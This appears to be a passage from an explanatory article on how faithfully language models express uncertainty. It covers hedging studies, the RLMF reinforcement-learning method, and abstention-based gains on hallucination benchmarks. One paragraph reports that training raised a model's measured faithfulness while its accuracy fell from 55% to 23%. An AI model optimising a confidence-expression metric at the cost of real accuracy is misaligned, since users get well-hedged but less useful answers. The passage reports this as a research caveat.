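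Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models scored between 0.36 and 0.54. They often sounded almost completely certain even when their answers varied widely. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, they scored between 0.50 and 0.62, still below the score for random hedging. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 0.7 for leading models. The decisiveness ratings are noisy, correlating only about 0.67 with people's ratings, but noise alone can't explain why models sounded certain so often.

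Post-training made little difference to these scores. The models included three stages of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which was also in Naboulsi's citation study.

| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | No instruction to hedge | Best prompt for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| After DPO | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Liu, Yona and colleagues take the right-hand column as a sign that reinforcement learning may help models follow instructions to express uncertainty. But the differences are small, and without such instructions the final model scored slightly lower than the earlier ones.

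Reasoning models show a similar weakness. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on difficult questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They rated each step of the reasoning and estimated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, internal activations, and ten alternative continuations from the same point. They also compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on examples of mathematical and scientific reasoning, and found that this training alone did not make the wording more faithful. Because those versions learned by imitation, the comparison provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

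The choice of estimate changes the results considerably. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, average faithfulness was 0.78 when judged by token probabilities and 0.66 when judged by alternative continuations. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model got only 6% of the final answers right, but its reasoning steps had an average decisiveness of 0.68, close to the 0.65 consistency of the continuations. A step can be correct even when the final answer is wrong, but the averages suggest that the model isn't always uncertain when its wording is confident.

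A model's hedges might also have stable meanings that differ from the ones people give them. If its answers were 90% consistent whenever it said "perhaps", a user could learn to read the word that way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, the study calculated the average consistency of sentences containing it, then used this average to predict the consistency of other sentences with the same hedge.

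The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within one dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a phrase that signals one level of confidence on one kind of question may signal quite a different level on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had small errors in both cases (0.08 and 0.12), but partly because its answers were similarly consistent whichever hedge it used, so a reader would learn little from its choice of hedge.

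Most models seemed to rank hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of the similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included as a category and 0.27 without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Whether a sentence is hedged is therefore more informative than whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

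Training models directly for faithfulness works better. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on answers hedged to match how consistent the models' sampled answers were. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning. Their models attach a numerical confidence to each sentence and are rewarded for matching it to the consistency of the sampled answers. Smaller parts of the reward cover accuracy, format, and agreement between confidence and accuracy.

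The full method, RLMF, also asks the model to predict what share of its own confidence scores are close to its sampled consistency. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $F_{\text{actual}}$ the true share, then

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than its group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1+Z$. This multiplier is 2 for a perfect prediction and 1.91 when the model predicts 90% but the true share is 60%. Because even poor predictions nearly double the faithfulness part, some of RLMF's gain over plain reinforcement learning may come from giving faithfulness more weight.

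The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. In the table, the scores for reinforcement learning and RLMF use the numerical confidence, and the other scores use the wording. The Brier score compares the consistency of the samples with whether the answer was right, so it doesn't depend on the wording.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
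| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
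| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prompt only | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5 | Prompt only | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

RLMF brought both small models well above the 0.75 that always stating 50% confidence would earn. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, so the training mostly changed the confidence it expressed. Llama's accuracy rose by ten points, but plain reinforcement learning produced nearly all of that gain too. Llama's Brier score was also worse after RLMF than after plain reinforcement learning, so the consistency that its stated confidence now tracked was a poorer guide to the truth.

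Another result shows that faithfulness can rise while accuracy falls. When the researchers picked the training questions at random, instead of using the model's judgements of its own performance, Qwen's faithfulness still rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. Measuring only how well the model expressed its uncertainty would have shown a clear improvement, even though the model had become much less useful.

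A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites each answer with hedges that suit the confidence scores. Faithfulness after rewriting was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. This step can match the wording to the original model's confidence without correcting any of its claims. The hedges would still help a reader if the model's answers vary more when it is wrong.

### What deployed models show

Comparisons between commercial models can't isolate the effect of a training method, but they can show whether errors were replaced by correct answers or by abstentions. *Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI article, compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

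Gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but its share of right answers was also two points lower, so the overall improvement came from abstaining. The abstentions were selective. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it abstained as often as the newer model, its share of right answers would have fallen much further, to about 12% of all questions. But more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong.

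More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis (2025), which benchmarks AI models. In November 2025 it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions in economically important fields. The test's main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first because of its low hallucination rate, while models from OpenAI and xAI ranked highly because they gave more right answers.

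When Artificial Analysis lists both a model's index and its accuracy, subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. Most of the responses that are neither correct nor wrong are abstentions.

| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
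| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro resembles OpenAI's earlier case. Wrong answers fell by 18 points and right answers hardly changed, so the net gain came almost entirely from abstaining. By contrast, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but its error rate was close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Claude Fable 5.1 has as few wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 points more right ones, and abstention can't explain that difference.

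Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate doesn't show this difference. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't right, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have abstained. The figures in the table imply a rate of about 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, although both answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Fable's rate is higher only because it answered more questions correctly, which left fewer to abstain on. MiniCPM5-1B at one point had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's listing, at 1%. A model with about a billion parameters holds few obscure facts, so it probably got this result by declining to answer nearly everything it didn't know.

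As of October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The third most accurate entry answers 66% of questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon and the top-scoring setting of Claude Opus 5.5 are below it in accuracy, so they answer at most about 12% and 18% of questions incorrectly, respectively. GPT-6 Astra led an earlier version of the ranking with 44, and by the same reasoning it answered at most about 21% incorrectly. Differences of two or three points mean little, since Fable's index moved from 43 to 46 between the two listings.

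Since late 2025, the highest accuracy has risen from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 68% for Claude Fable 5.1, and several models now give far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro did. The higher accuracy could come from larger models, newer pretraining data or better recall through reasoning, as well as from methods that target hallucination.

Developers rarely disclose which training step caused a change. An increase in abstention like the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro could come from a penalty for wrong answers, new fine-tuning examples, or preference pairs that favour "I don't know". The published totals would look the same in each case. Stated confidence is even harder to assess from outside because recent model reports lack calibration results, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found.
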